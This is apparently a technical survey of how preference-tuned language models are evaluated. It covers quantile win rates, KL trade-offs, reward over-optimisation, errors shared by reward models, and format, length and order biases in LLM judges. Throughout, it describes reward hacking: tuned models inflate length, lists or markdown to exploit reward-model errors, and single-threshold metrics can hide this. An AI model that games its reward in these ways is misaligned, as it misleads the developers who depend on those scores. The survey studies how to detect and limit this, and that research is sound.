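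Using plain rank as the reward also gave a better trade-off between ordinary win rate and KL divergence than IPO, BoNBoN and BOND on both Anthropic tasks, and a similar one on summaries. Balashankar and colleagues attribute this partly to less reward hacking. In a separate test, they added a stock phrase such as "Sure" to the preferred responses in the training data, then to the worse responses in the test data. Calibrated reward models, which score responses by rank, picked the better response more often than ordinary reward models did. Converting scores to exact ranks never changes the order of two responses to the same prompt, so the improvement presumably came from how they trained the calibrated models.

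### The cheapest way past one threshold

A developer could also train directly for a quantile win rate, with a reward of 1 for a response above the threshold and 0 for any other. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) proves that multiplying each response's probability by exp(λR), where R is its reward, and then rescaling gives the smallest KL divergence for a required average reward. If R can only be 0 or 1, all responses above the threshold get the same multiplier, and all others share a lower one.

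We can also see this by splitting the divergence into parts. Let p be the share of the reference model's responses that pass, and w the share of the tuned model's. Then

KL = w · ln(w/p) + (1 − w) · ln((1 − w)/(1 − p)) + w · KL_pass + (1 − w) · KL_fail,

where KL_pass and KL_fail measure how far the tuned model has changed the relative probabilities within each group. The last two terms can't be negative, and neither affects the win rate. The cheapest model sets both to zero by leaving the proportions within each group alone.

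At the 85th quantile, p = 0.15. To win 90% of the time, the tuned model makes every passing response 6 times as likely and every failing response 0.118 times as likely. The cost is

0.9 · ln 6 + 0.1 · ln 0.118 ≈ 1.40 nats.

The model's passing responses have an average rank of 0.925 and its failing ones 0.425, so its random-sample win rate is 0.9 × 0.925 + 0.1 × 0.425 = 87.5%. Best-of-n passes the same threshold 90% of the time when n is about 14.2 (training on log rank can target a fractional n).

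| Model | KL (nats) | Random response | 85th quantile | 95th quantile | Bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the 85th | 1.40 | 87.5% | 90% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Best-of-10 | 1.40 | 91% | 80% | 40% | almost never |
| Best-of-n, n ≈ 14.2 | 1.72 | 93% | 90% | 52% | almost never |

At equal KL divergence, the model trained for the threshold has a win rate 10 points higher than best-of-10 at the 85th quantile, but 10 points lower at the 95th and more than 3 points lower against random responses. Its training objective depends only on whether a response passes the threshold, not on how far above or below it the response falls. An evaluator who plotted only the 85th quantile would judge the model clearly better than best-of-10. Plotting a second threshold, or the win rate against random responses, would reveal the specialisation.

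Winning every time at the 85th quantile would mean drawing evenly from the top 15% of responses, which would take 1.90 nats. ReST, a 2023 method that *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* mentions, similarly fine-tunes on responses whose rewards pass a quantile threshold.

### Did the matching thresholds favour the transformed reward?

Wang and colleagues trained their helpfulness models on a log-sigmoid reward that flattens above the 85th quantile, then counted a response as a win if it passed that quantile. A critic could say that they trained for the test. Training on the raw reward uses part of the KL divergence to improve responses that are already good, which this test doesn't measure.

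A model specialised for the 85th quantile, in the way the table above shows, should do relatively badly at the 95th and against random responses. The models tuned on the transformed reward did better at every quantile tested and in the judge's comparisons with random responses, so their results do not look like this kind of specialisation. They also did better on harmlessness, where the training threshold came from a stock refusal and so did not match the scoring threshold.

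Scoring with a separate reward, T5-XXL, is a weaker answer to the objection that the model is trained on the quantity that scores it. It guards against a model that exploits errors specific to the training reward. But if the two rewards mostly agree, a response just above the 85th percentile on one will usually be near the 85th percentile on the other, so training to beat one threshold will still help the model beat the other.

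The transformed reward also flattens too gradually to treat all responses above the threshold equally. With β = 0.1, which is within Wang and colleagues' range, training still multiplies the probability of a response two units above the threshold by a factor about six times as large as for a response one unit above it. For the model in the previous table that departs least from the reference model, the two factors would be equal.

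None of the replies answers a broader objection, which is that both win rates ignore the size of a win and so tend to favour any reward that levels off, wherever the threshold is. To see how much, suppose that training, scoring and judging all use one perfect reward, so that reward hacking is impossible. Suppose also that the reference rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that both tuned models are ideal solutions at 2.88 nats, the value that β = 0.1 gives for the transformed reward.

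| Training reward | Random response | 85th quantile | 95th quantile | 99th quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 95.5% | 91% | 78% | 53% |
| Transformed, threshold at the 85th | 97.7% | 99% | 87% | 49% |

The transformed-reward model does better on three of the four measures, although the raw-reward model has the higher mean reward (2.40 against 2.33). The match between the training and evaluation thresholds explains little of this advantage. The lead is larger at the 95th quantile than at the 85th, and if we lower the training threshold to the median and reduce β to keep the KL divergence the same, the model still beats the 85th quantile about 99% of the time.

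So the overlap between the training and scoring thresholds probably did not produce the result. But a higher win rate at equal KL divergence is not by itself evidence of less reward hacking, since the transformed reward would have had a higher win rate here even if there were no hacking. Evidence on hacking has to come from elsewhere in the study, such as the drop in irrelevant advice to see a professional. In the example, the raw reward has the higher win rate only above a point between the 95th and 99th quantiles, and Wang and colleagues report no results above the 95th.

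## What if the scoring reward misranks the best responses?

The last comparison assumed a perfect reward. A real training reward makes errors, and tuning favours the responses that the reward overrates. A separate scoring reward can expose this, but only if it does not overrate the same responses.

Suppose that, across the reference model's responses to a prompt, the training reward equals true quality plus one error and the scoring reward equals true quality plus another. Quality and both errors are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if the training reward's error is independent of quality, the average quality of responses with a given training reward is that reward multiplied by

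Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

which is one half here. Responses with a training reward of 3 therefore have an average quality of 1.5. If the two errors have correlation ρ, the average scoring reward of the same responses is 3(1 + ρ)/2. Independent errors give the correct figure, 1.5. A correlation of 0.5 gives 2.25, and a correlation of 1 gives 3, the same inflated figure as the training reward.

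In this example, quality always rises with the training reward, but more slowly. When Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, they attributed it mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where extra length helps.

### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold reward

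Human labels are too expensive to measure quality at many points in a tuning run, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90% of these labels and then served as training rewards for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the training reward was still rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

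best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the factor is about 7.4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

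Larger reward models and more preference data both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit formula for the effect of data size. It also defines over-optimisation more narrowly, as only the stage at which a higher training reward strictly lowers the true reward.

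Two findings from Gao and colleagues affect how to read plots of win rate against KL divergence. First, adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Second, reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so they advise against using KL to compare the two. Comparisons at equal KL are safer between models tuned with the same algorithm, as in the main plots of Wang and colleagues.

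The gold model has no errors in this setup because its scores define quality, but a developer's scoring reward is only another estimate of quality. Gao and colleagues note that their results might not carry over to real settings because reward models' errors may be substantially correlated.

### Errors that reward models share

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied this correlation with real preference data. They pretrained Google's T5 text model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The models in each group of 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary preference data. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, for example, the smallest models averaged 66.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

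The reward models disagreed much more about the selected responses. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, models from other pretraining runs scored its choices much lower than models from the same run did. Two reward models from different runs picked different responses from 16 candidates more than half the time. A scoring reward with the same pretraining as the training reward is therefore likely to overestimate the benefit of tuning. Eisenstein and colleagues think this affected an earlier Anthropic study, whose two reward models were trained on separate halves of the preference data but built on base models with the same pretraining data.

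Sharing preference data causes a similar problem. Eisenstein and colleagues scored responses mainly with the larger T5-XXL, which was trained on the same preferences as the training rewards. As a check, they also used PaLM-2-Large, a language model not trained on those preferences, to compare responses. Both evaluations gave broadly similar results, but PaLM-2-Large's comparisons showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as KL grew.

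Combining several reward models helps with errors that differ between them. On a summarisation task, best-of-n with a single reward model won 85.3% of comparisons with the SFT model, as scored by T5-XXL. Averaging five reward models raised this to 87.3% when they shared a pretraining run and to 90% when they came from different runs.

Averaging five reward models did not remove the errors they all made. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the helpfulness data were lists, so there was no sign that people liked lists better. After tuning on the average reward, roughly half the responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the models were tuned for summary quality. Tuning for factual consistency made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models may make the same mistakes when they extrapolate far beyond their training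 data.

Wang and colleagues' T5-XXL scoring reward learned from the same preferences as their T5-base training reward, so it may also give higher scores to responses with lists.

This affects how to read Wang and colleagues' binned plots of the two models' scores. Even if T5-base made only random errors, T5-XXL scores would rise more slowly than T5-base scores, as in the example with normal errors. Stronger evidence of misranking would be T5-XXL scores that level off or fall among the responses with the highest T5-base scores. Errors that both models make would keep the T5-XXL scores rising, so the plots probably understate the over-optimisation that Wang and colleagues report. The plots are also noisiest at the high end, because the bins have equal width and some may contain as few as 11 responses.

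### Why errors near the top matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive how much an error costs at different points in the ranking. Let f be the function that turns a response's true quantile rank into the rank that the training reward gives it. Ideal tuning gives a response with training rank t a weight proportional to e^(t/β), and the response's true rank is f⁻¹(t). The true win rate against a random reference response is therefore

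∫₀¹ f⁻¹(t) · e^(t/β) dt / (β · (e^(1/β) − 1)).

The KL divergence depends only on β, because tuning reweights the training ranks in the same way whether or not they are correct. Ranking errors therefore change how good the tuned model's responses are at a given divergence, and errors at high ranks do the most harm because the weight grows exponentially with rank.

The theorem assumes that true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that training rewards have the same even spread, and that tuning reaches its ideal solution. Quantile ranks satisfy the first two conditions by definition, but a raw Bradley–Terry reward does not. The theorem also makes the stronger assumption that the training reward depends only on true quality, so equally good responses get equal rewards. This assumption fails if a shortcut such as list formatting raises a response's reward above that of an equally good one.

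Zhang and colleagues calculate the results when the training reward ranks all responses correctly, reverses the whole order, reverses only the best responses, or reverses only the worst. They conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the best responses, and that correctly ranking a small share of top responses is enough for good results at moderate KL.

### Reversing the top tenth

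Suppose the training reward ranks the bottom 90% of responses correctly but reverses the order of the top 10%. The response with the highest training reward is then truly at the 90th percentile, and the best response has a training rank of only 0.9. With β = 0.02, the KL divergence is 2.9 nats.

Let s = 1 − t be a response's distance from the top of the training ranking. Under the tuned model, s is almost exactly exponentially distributed with mean 0.02. The average training rank is therefore 0.98, so the tuned model appears to beat a random reference response 98% of the time.

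The chance that s exceeds 0.1 is e^(−5), or 0.7%, so nearly all the tuned model's responses come from the reversed region. Their true rank is 0.9 + s, which averages about 0.92. Including the remaining 0.7% gives a true win rate of 91.9% against random samples.

With a correct training reward, a response would beat the 95th quantile whenever s was below 0.05, which happens with probability 1 − e^(−2.5), or 92%. With the reversal, its true rank exceeds 0.95 only if s is between 0.05 and 0.1. The probability of that is

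e^(−2.5) − e^(−5) = 0.082 − 0.007 = 0.075,

so the true win rate at the 95th quantile is 7.5%. At the 85th quantile, a response wins whenever s is below 0.15, with or without the reversal, and the win rate is 99.9% in both cases.

The same calculation for other penalties shows how the error grows as tuning gets stronger. "Apparent" win rates use the training reward, and "true" ones use true quality.

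| β | KL (nats) | Random, apparent | Random, true | 85th, both | 95th, apparent | 95th, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 90% | 89% | 78% | 39% | 24% |
| 0.04 | 2.2 | 96% | 93% | 98% | 71% | 20% |
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 98% | 92% | 99.9% | 92% | 7.5% |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 99% | 91% | over 99.9% | 99% | 0.7% |

The true win rate against random samples peaks at about 2.3 nats and then falls slowly towards 90%. The true win rate against the 95th quantile peaks earlier, at 1.6 nats, and never exceeds 25%. Beyond about 3.1 nats it is below the reference model's 5%, so tuning has made excellent responses rarer than they were in the reference model.

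An error changes the win rate at a threshold only if it moves responses across that threshold. This error only reorders responses above the 90th percentile, so it doesn't affect the win rate against the 85th quantile. Using the 95th quantile can reveal it if the scoring reward ranks the top responses correctly. A scoring reward with the same reversal would still give a win rate of 92%. If it had the reversal on only half the prompts, the win rate would be about 50%, which could be mistaken for a good result.

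Wang and colleagues' main helpfulness plot uses the 85th quantile, so ranking errors confined to the top 15% of responses would not affect it. Such errors could affect their extra plot, which uses the 95th quantile, and the transformed reward still did better than the raw one there. But this reassures us only about errors that T5-XXL does not share with T5-base.

Whether errors at the top matter most depends on how strong the tuning is. Suppose the training reward ranks the top 10% of responses correctly and reverses the bottom 90%. At β = 0.02, the true random-sample win rate is 97.4%, almost as good as with a perfect reward. At β = 0.1, it is only 64%, compared with 89% when only the top 10% is reversed, because more than a third of the tuned model's responses still come from the bottom 90%. If the two errors affect equal shares of responses, the error at the top is worse at both settings,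 since reversing only the bottom 10% has almost no effect.

### Better grading of strong responses

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory by tuning Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B-Base with rewards from rubrics. A rubric lists yes-or-no criteria for a prompt, such as whether a medical answer recommends urgent imaging. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. GPT-4.1 wrote the first rubrics from the prompts alone, then refined them by comparing pairs of responses and adding criteria that distinguished the two. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most diverse set drew on several strong models.

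GPT-4.1 also judged the tuned models against Qwen3-8B, a stronger relative of the starting model. The last two columns of the table show how often each rubric matched the judge on pairs of responses from Qwen3-8B (strong pairs) or from the untuned Qwen3-8B-Base (weak pairs).

| Rubric | Health win rate | Finance win rate | Accuracy on strong pairs | Accuracy on weak pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
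| One good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The untuned model won 10.8% of comparisons on health and 5.8% on finance. Zhang and colleagues counted tied scores as errors, so a rubric with accuracy below 50% did not necessarily do worse than chance.

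The comparison between one good pair and one great pair supports the theory most clearly. The great pair made rubrics more accurate on strong responses and slightly less accurate on weak ones, yet the resulting tuned model was better in both domains and on two sets of general prompts. The last two rows support the theory less clearly. Adding diversity improved the tuned model even though accuracy on strong pairs fell by 1.3 points, but with 1,000 prompts that drop may be sampling error.

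In longer training runs on health and finance, models tuned on the first rubrics or on rubrics refined with a single pair peaked early, then declined quickly. With diverse great pairs, the decline came much later. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results, so that differences between two models' judgements would not confuse the comparison. However, any error GPT-4.1 made in both roles would go unnoticed. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics based on expert judgement, provides a more independent check. The score there rose from 0.300 with the first rubrics to 0.351 with the most diverse ones.

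### What a small pairwise error guarantees

An ordinary accuracy test can easily miss a reward model that ranks the top tenth of responses in reverse. Sriraman and Block measure a reward model's pairwise error, ε, as how often it disagrees with true quality about which of two random reference responses is better, counting a disagreement over whether they tie as half an error. Without ties, reversing the top tenth changes the order only when both responses come from that tenth, so ε is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. An evaluator could find 99% agreement on random pairs even though the true win rate at the 95th quantile had fallen from 92% to 7.5%. Reversing the bottom 90% gives an error of 81% but does much less damage at β = 0.02.

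Small pairwise error does guarantee a high true random-sample win rate if tuning is mild. Suppose the tuned model makes no response more than M times as likely as the reference model does. A pair with one tuned and one reference response is then at most M times as likely to be one that the reward model misorders, so

true win rate ≥ apparent win rate − M · ε.

For best-of-n, M is n. With a pairwise error of 1%, best-of-4 has an apparent win rate of 80% and a true one of at least 76%. At the same error rate, the true win rate for best-of-64 could be up to 64 points below the apparent one, so the bound is no longer useful. The bound can also be far below the true win rate. In the reversed-top-tenth example at β = 0.02, M is 50, so the bound guarantees a true win rate of only 48%, but the actual rate is 92%.

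The full theorem compares best-of-n with any better model a developer might want to match. Increasing n makes it easier to find responses as good as that model's, but also gives the reward model's errors more influence. Sriraman and Block prove that, with a well-chosen n, best-of-n is optimal up to constant and logarithmic factors among methods that only sample and score responses. Earlier work had found it suboptimal for expected reward, which a few rare, very valuable responses can affect much more than they affect a win rate.

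The guarantee is hard to apply to real reward models. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, even T5-XXL agreed with human choices on only 71.5% of helpfulness pairs. Some of those disagreements reflect inconsistent human choices, so the true pairwise error is unknown. But with an error of only 10%, best-of-4 could lose 40 points.

Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that draws N responses and returns a random one from the top 1/M by reward, instead of the single highest. Its exposure to reward errors depends on M, so drawing more samples does not increase reward hacking, but the developer still has to choose M well. With M = 10 and many samples, the reversed ranking within the top tenth does no harm, because the variant chooses evenly from the whole tenth. Its true win rate is 95% against a random response and 50% against one at the 95th percentile. With M = 20, it would return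 only responses truly between the 90th and 95th percentiles, so it would never beat one at the 95th.

These results apply when the opponent is the reference model. Against another opponent, the possible loss from reward errors can be up to L times as large, where L is the largest ratio between the opponent's probability for a response and the reference model's. The variant's error from using a limited number of samples also shrinks more slowly, in proportion to √(M/N) instead of 1/N. This is because the opponent's scores may cluster near the cutoff for the top 1/M, so a small error in estimating the cutoff can change the result of many comparisons. Ignoring constants, reducing this sampling error to 0.01 with M = 10 takes 100,000 samples, compared with 100 against the reference model.

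A quantile threshold is the extreme case because it acts as an opponent whose scores are all at a single point, so no finite L describes it. Replacing the point with a band one percentile wide gives L = 100, and a pairwise error of 1% then allows a loss of at least 100 points. A small pairwise error therefore gives no useful guarantee for a quantile win rate.

### Comparing whole distributions of rewards

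An evaluator can compare all the scores, since a single threshold can miss an error and an average can hide it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this for repeated tuning in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, they collected new preferences on the latest tuned model's responses, trained a new reward model and tuned again. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences and served as the gold standard. The tuned model had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models used to tune it had 70 million.

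Wolf and colleagues argue that the usual comparison of mean scores misses differences among the highest rewards, which have a larger effect on tuning. They therefore standardised the scores and compared their distributions with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For training scores a and a′ and gold scores b and b′, its square is

E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 · E[k(a, b)],

where k measures how close two scores are. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, the three terms cancel. With a suitable k, any difference in distribution gives a positive value, even if the means are equal.

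They measured both the mean scores and the MMD on 2,000 unseen prompts throughout tuning. When they trained each new reward model on all the preferences collected so far and restarted tuning from the SFT model, the gap between the mean scores narrowed from round to round. The MMD fell early in tuning but rose again at high KL in every round, most steeply in the first. The means alone would have made the later reward models look more reliable than they were. Repeated tuning was still worthwhile, because beyond about 200 nats the first round's gold score fell below zero, while the later rounds' scores stayed positive. Improvements levelled off after about three rounds.

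The result of this comparison depends on which model's responses are used. If a reward reverses the order of the top tenth of the reference model's responses, its ranks on those responses have exactly the same distribution as the true quality ranks, so the MMD of the ranks is zero. On the tuned model's responses at β = 0.02, most training ranks are just below 1 and most true ranks are just above 0.9, so the two distributions clearly differ.

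Evaluators who already measure win rates can make a similar comparison by plotting the tuned model's win-rate curve once with the training reward and once with the scoring reward. If the scoring reward ranks responses correctly, the two curves in this example coincide up to the 90th percentile and separate above it, which shows where the error is. However, two rewards can give identical curves and still rank the responses differently, because the curves don't show which response received which score. Evaluators can see this by plotting each response's two scores against each other, as Wang and colleagues did in binned form.

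## What if the judge and the reward prefer different responses?

A judge picks between two responses without scoring either, so it can't compare a response directly with the 85th quantile of reward. It has to compare it with another response, such as the reference response whose reward is closest to that quantile. But a judge may prefer one response to another even if both have the same reward. If one is short and accurate and the other is long and neatly formatted, the judge may prefer the tuned model's response to the short one but not to the long one.

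### Separating the opponent from the scorer

The main figure of Wang and colleagues pairs the judge with random responses and the scoring reward with a high quantile, so a gap between the two sets of results has no single cause. Separating the causes takes four win rates:

| Scorer | Random reference response | High-reward opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Main figure | Apparently not reported |
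| Scoring reward | Apparently not reported | Main figure, with more quantiles in the appendix |

Win rates in the same row differ only in the opponent, and those in the same column differ only in the scorer. The appendix describes the judge only as comparing tuned responses with sampled SFT responses. The appendix's extra plots cover both random samples and quantiles. Their caption refers readers to the main figure for details, so the plots probably pair opponents and scorers as that figure does.

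Computing the missing win rate against random responses under the scoring reward takes almost no extra work, because the reference responses already scored for the threshold can serve as opponents. Readers can also bound it using published quantile win rates, because the win rate never rises as the quantile increases, and the area under this curve is the win rate against a random response. For best-of-4, win rates of 94%, 68%, 48% and 19% at the 50th, 75th, 85th and 95th quantiles put the area between 71% and 86%, and the true value is 80%.

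To estimate the judge's missing win rate, the evaluator can pick a reference response near the quantile for each prompt and have the judge compare it with the tuned response. If the judge has already compared tuned responses with random ones, the evaluator can instead score the random responses and keep only the comparisons in which they ranked between, say, the 80th and 90th percentiles. This needs no new verdicts but discards nine-tenths of the old ones. With 500 prompts and four random responses for each, about 200 comparisons remain, and the standard error is roughly 3.5 percentage points.

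An evaluator with enough verdicts could plot the judge's win rate against opponents at every reward quantile. The curve's average height always equals the judge's win rate against random responses, because picking a quantile at random and taking the response there is the same as picking a random response. If the judge's preferences are unrelated to the reward, the curve is flat.

### How strong is a high-reward opponent?

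Suppose that each reference response has a reward and also a value to the judge, which always picks the response with the higher value. Across the responses to a prompt, the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A response at the reward's 85th quantile has a reward of 1.036, so its value to the judge has mean 1.036ρ and variance 1 − ρ². The value of a random opponent has mean 0 and variance 1. The chance that the judge prefers the high-reward response is therefore

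Φ(1.036ρ / √(2 − ρ²)).

| Correlation | Judge and reward agree on random pairs | Response at 85th quantile beats a random one | Response at 95th quantile beats a random one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 76% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 65% | 73% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A high-reward opponent can be much weaker when a judge, rather than the reward, decides the winner. If the judge's scores and the reward have a correlation of 0.5, the response at the 85th percentile of reward beats a random one 65% of the time. The reference model would then beat this opponent 35% of the time, compared with 15% if the judge and the reward agreed.

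Evaluators can estimate the correlation ρ from how often the judge and the reward agree on which of two random responses is better. In this example, they agree with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. Eisenstein and colleagues' T5-XXL agreed with people on 71.5% of helpfulness pairs. If the judge and the reward agreed that often on random reference responses, ρ would be about 0.63, and the response at the 85th percentile would beat a random one 70% of the time.

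The same example gives all four win rates for a tuned model. Suppose ideal tuning on the scoring reward raises the mean of that reward by 1.5 standard deviations, at a KL divergence of 1.1 nats from the reference model. The mean value to the judge then rises by 1.5ρ.

| Opponent | Scoring reward | Judge, correlation 0.8 | Judge, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reference response | 86% | 80% | 70% |
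| 85th quantile of the reward | 68% | 62% | 57% |

With a correlation of 0.5, replacing random responses with high-reward ones lowers the reward's win rate by 18 points, and scoring with the judge instead of the reward lowers the win rate against random responses by 15 points. An evaluator who paired scorers and opponents as Wang and colleagues did would report 70% for the judge against random responses and 68% for the reward against high-reward responses. The two effects nearly cancel in this pair, so the harder opponent appears to make almost no difference.

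Agreement can be much lower than in these examples. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, a judge compared the highest-reward response out of 16 to each prompt with another of the 16 chosen at random. The first response always had the higher reward, but the judge preferred it in 58.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, about what a correlation of 0.15 would produce in the normal example. This is an extreme case because the researchers had trained the reward to distinguish expert demonstrations from the model's responses, not to rank several responses from one model. The researchers suggest that the 16 responses may also have been too similar for selection to help much.

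### Format, length and order

Judges also disagree with rewards, and with people, because of features that have little to do with quality. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on pairs of responses that an unbiased judge should call a tie. One set paired the same content in markdown (headings, bullets or bold type) and in plain prose. Another paired a response with an expanded version about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer response minus the share for the other, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

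| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

The length scores come from only 50 pairs, so their margins of error are nearly 0.3, and the scores for Claude and GPT-4o are not clearly different from zero. The judges did not favour length blindly. When the shorter response was a cut-off version of the longer one, each of the five judges chose the complete response at least 88% of the time.

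Readers might find markdown clearer, in which case the judges' preference for it would not be a bias. To check, Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the format pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. The sample is small, but the gap is large for most judges.

Evidence on order is less consistent. *CARE* (2026), a paper on combining several judges, cites earlier work in which swapping the order of two responses reversed up to 30% of verdicts. Soumik found almost no order bias, with scores of at most 0.04, and suggests that newer models have improved. But his test used identical responses and allowed ties, and a judge could call identical texts a tie yet still favour the first of two slightly different texts.

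In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made fifteen judges choose a winner and found larger order effects. Their estimates imply that, given two equally good responses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would pick the first one about 81% of the time, GPT-5.1 about 72% and DeepSeek-chat only 8%. The estimates for the strongest judges are rough because they come from at most three sets of 30 answers each. *DIAL* (2026) also notes that sensitivity to order varies with the judge, the task and how close the two responses are.

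Xu, Zeng and colleagues also tested elaboration by adding empty, authoritative-sounding clauses to some answers. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated answer in every pair with equal content, but it penalised obvious padding. The strongest judges showed little preference for elaboration, though again in very small samples. An evaluator therefore needs to test each judge to know whether it has a particular bias.

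### A bias that the judge and the reward share

A small bias in the training reward can produce a large change in the tuned model. Suppose 10% of the reference model's responses use markdown, and the training reward gives markdown a bonus of 0.2. On the Bradley–Terry scale, this bonus turns an even choice into a 55% preference for markdown. If the rest of the reward is unrelated to formatting, ideal tuning with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of markdown by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. The share of responses in markdown then rises from 10% to 45%.

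To see what this alone does to the judge's win rate, suppose that the responses are otherwise equally good. Let f be the tuned model's share of markdown responses, f₀ the reference model's share, and b the judge's bias score. A markdown response from the tuned model meets a plain reference response with probability f(1 − f₀), and the reverse happens with probability (1 − f)f₀. The difference between these probabilities is f − f₀, so

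win rate = ½ + (f − f₀) · b/2.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias score of 0.76, the win rate is 63%, although the content has not improved. GPT-4o's score of 0.10 gives 52%. People who chose markdown 57% of the time and plain text otherwise would also give about 52%. These calculations assume the bias is as strong when the responses differ in content as when they are two versions of the same content. It may well be weaker when the judge sees a clear difference in quality.

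If the scoring reward has the same bonus of 0.2 and scores have a standard deviation of 1, the quantile win rate also rises, but only from 15% to about 17%. A small advantage in format can produce many wins when a judge only picks a winner, but a response wins against the quantile only if its score passes the threshold. A larger bonus in the scoring reward would raise both win rates substantially.

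A bias towards lists could also have affected Wang and colleagues' results. Their raw-reward models wrote more lists than the models trained on the transformed reward. If the PaLM 2 judge also favoured lists, it would have helped the raw-reward models more, and the transformed reward's true advantage on helpfulness would be larger than the one measured. Showing the judge each pair in both orders would not have removed this bias.

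Sometimes the judge does not share the reward's bias. In one experiment from *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, the reward favoured long responses, and the mean response length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens during tuning. By the end, the reward scored the tuned model's responses above the expert demonstrations about 92% of the time. But the tuned model won only 58.1% of judged comparisons against the original instruction-tuned model, while the SFT model the run started from had won 79.0%. When the researchers kept updating the reward during training, the mean length stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate reached 85.8%.

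### What corrections can and cannot do

Showing the judge each pair in both orders removes most of the effect of order but leaves the effects of length and format. Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested how well they could identify the five best answers in a set of 30 from a judge's verdicts. With judges biased towards elaboration, they identified 61% of the five on average, whether or not they took a majority vote over both orders. The average rose to 85% when they subtracted the part of each answer's estimated quality that length could explain.

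Better prompts also help some judges. Soumik combined a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning and judging each pair of responses in both orders, and counted a tie when the two orders gave different verdicts. On 400 comparisons with human labels, this raised agreement with people by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement reached 71.0%, the highest of any judge. The improvements for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and not statistically significant. Some of the improvement may come from declaring more ties, since the human labels include ties.

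More comparisons with the same judge do not remove a bias. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, criticise leaderboards for relying on them, and propose a statistical model that estimates quality and several biases together. But Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove that pairwise verdicts alone can't separate quality from a bias towards length. Let v be a response's quality, ℓ its length, b the strength of the judge's length bias and k the advantage of coming first. They model the judge's choice between A, shown first, and B as

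P(judge picks A) = σ(v_A − v_B + b(ℓ_A − ℓ_B) + k).

If we add d · ℓ to every response's quality and subtract d from b, the two changes cancel and the model predicts the same verdicts. We therefore can't tell from the data whether longer responses are better or the judge merely overrates them. Multiplying the number of comparisons by 26 added no information about b. The order effect k does not have this problem, because the same pair can appear in both orders.

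Comparing several judges' verdicts can show that one judge favours length more than another does. But it can't reveal a bias that all the judges share, because subtracting d from every judge's b, with the same change to quality, still leaves all the predictions unchanged.

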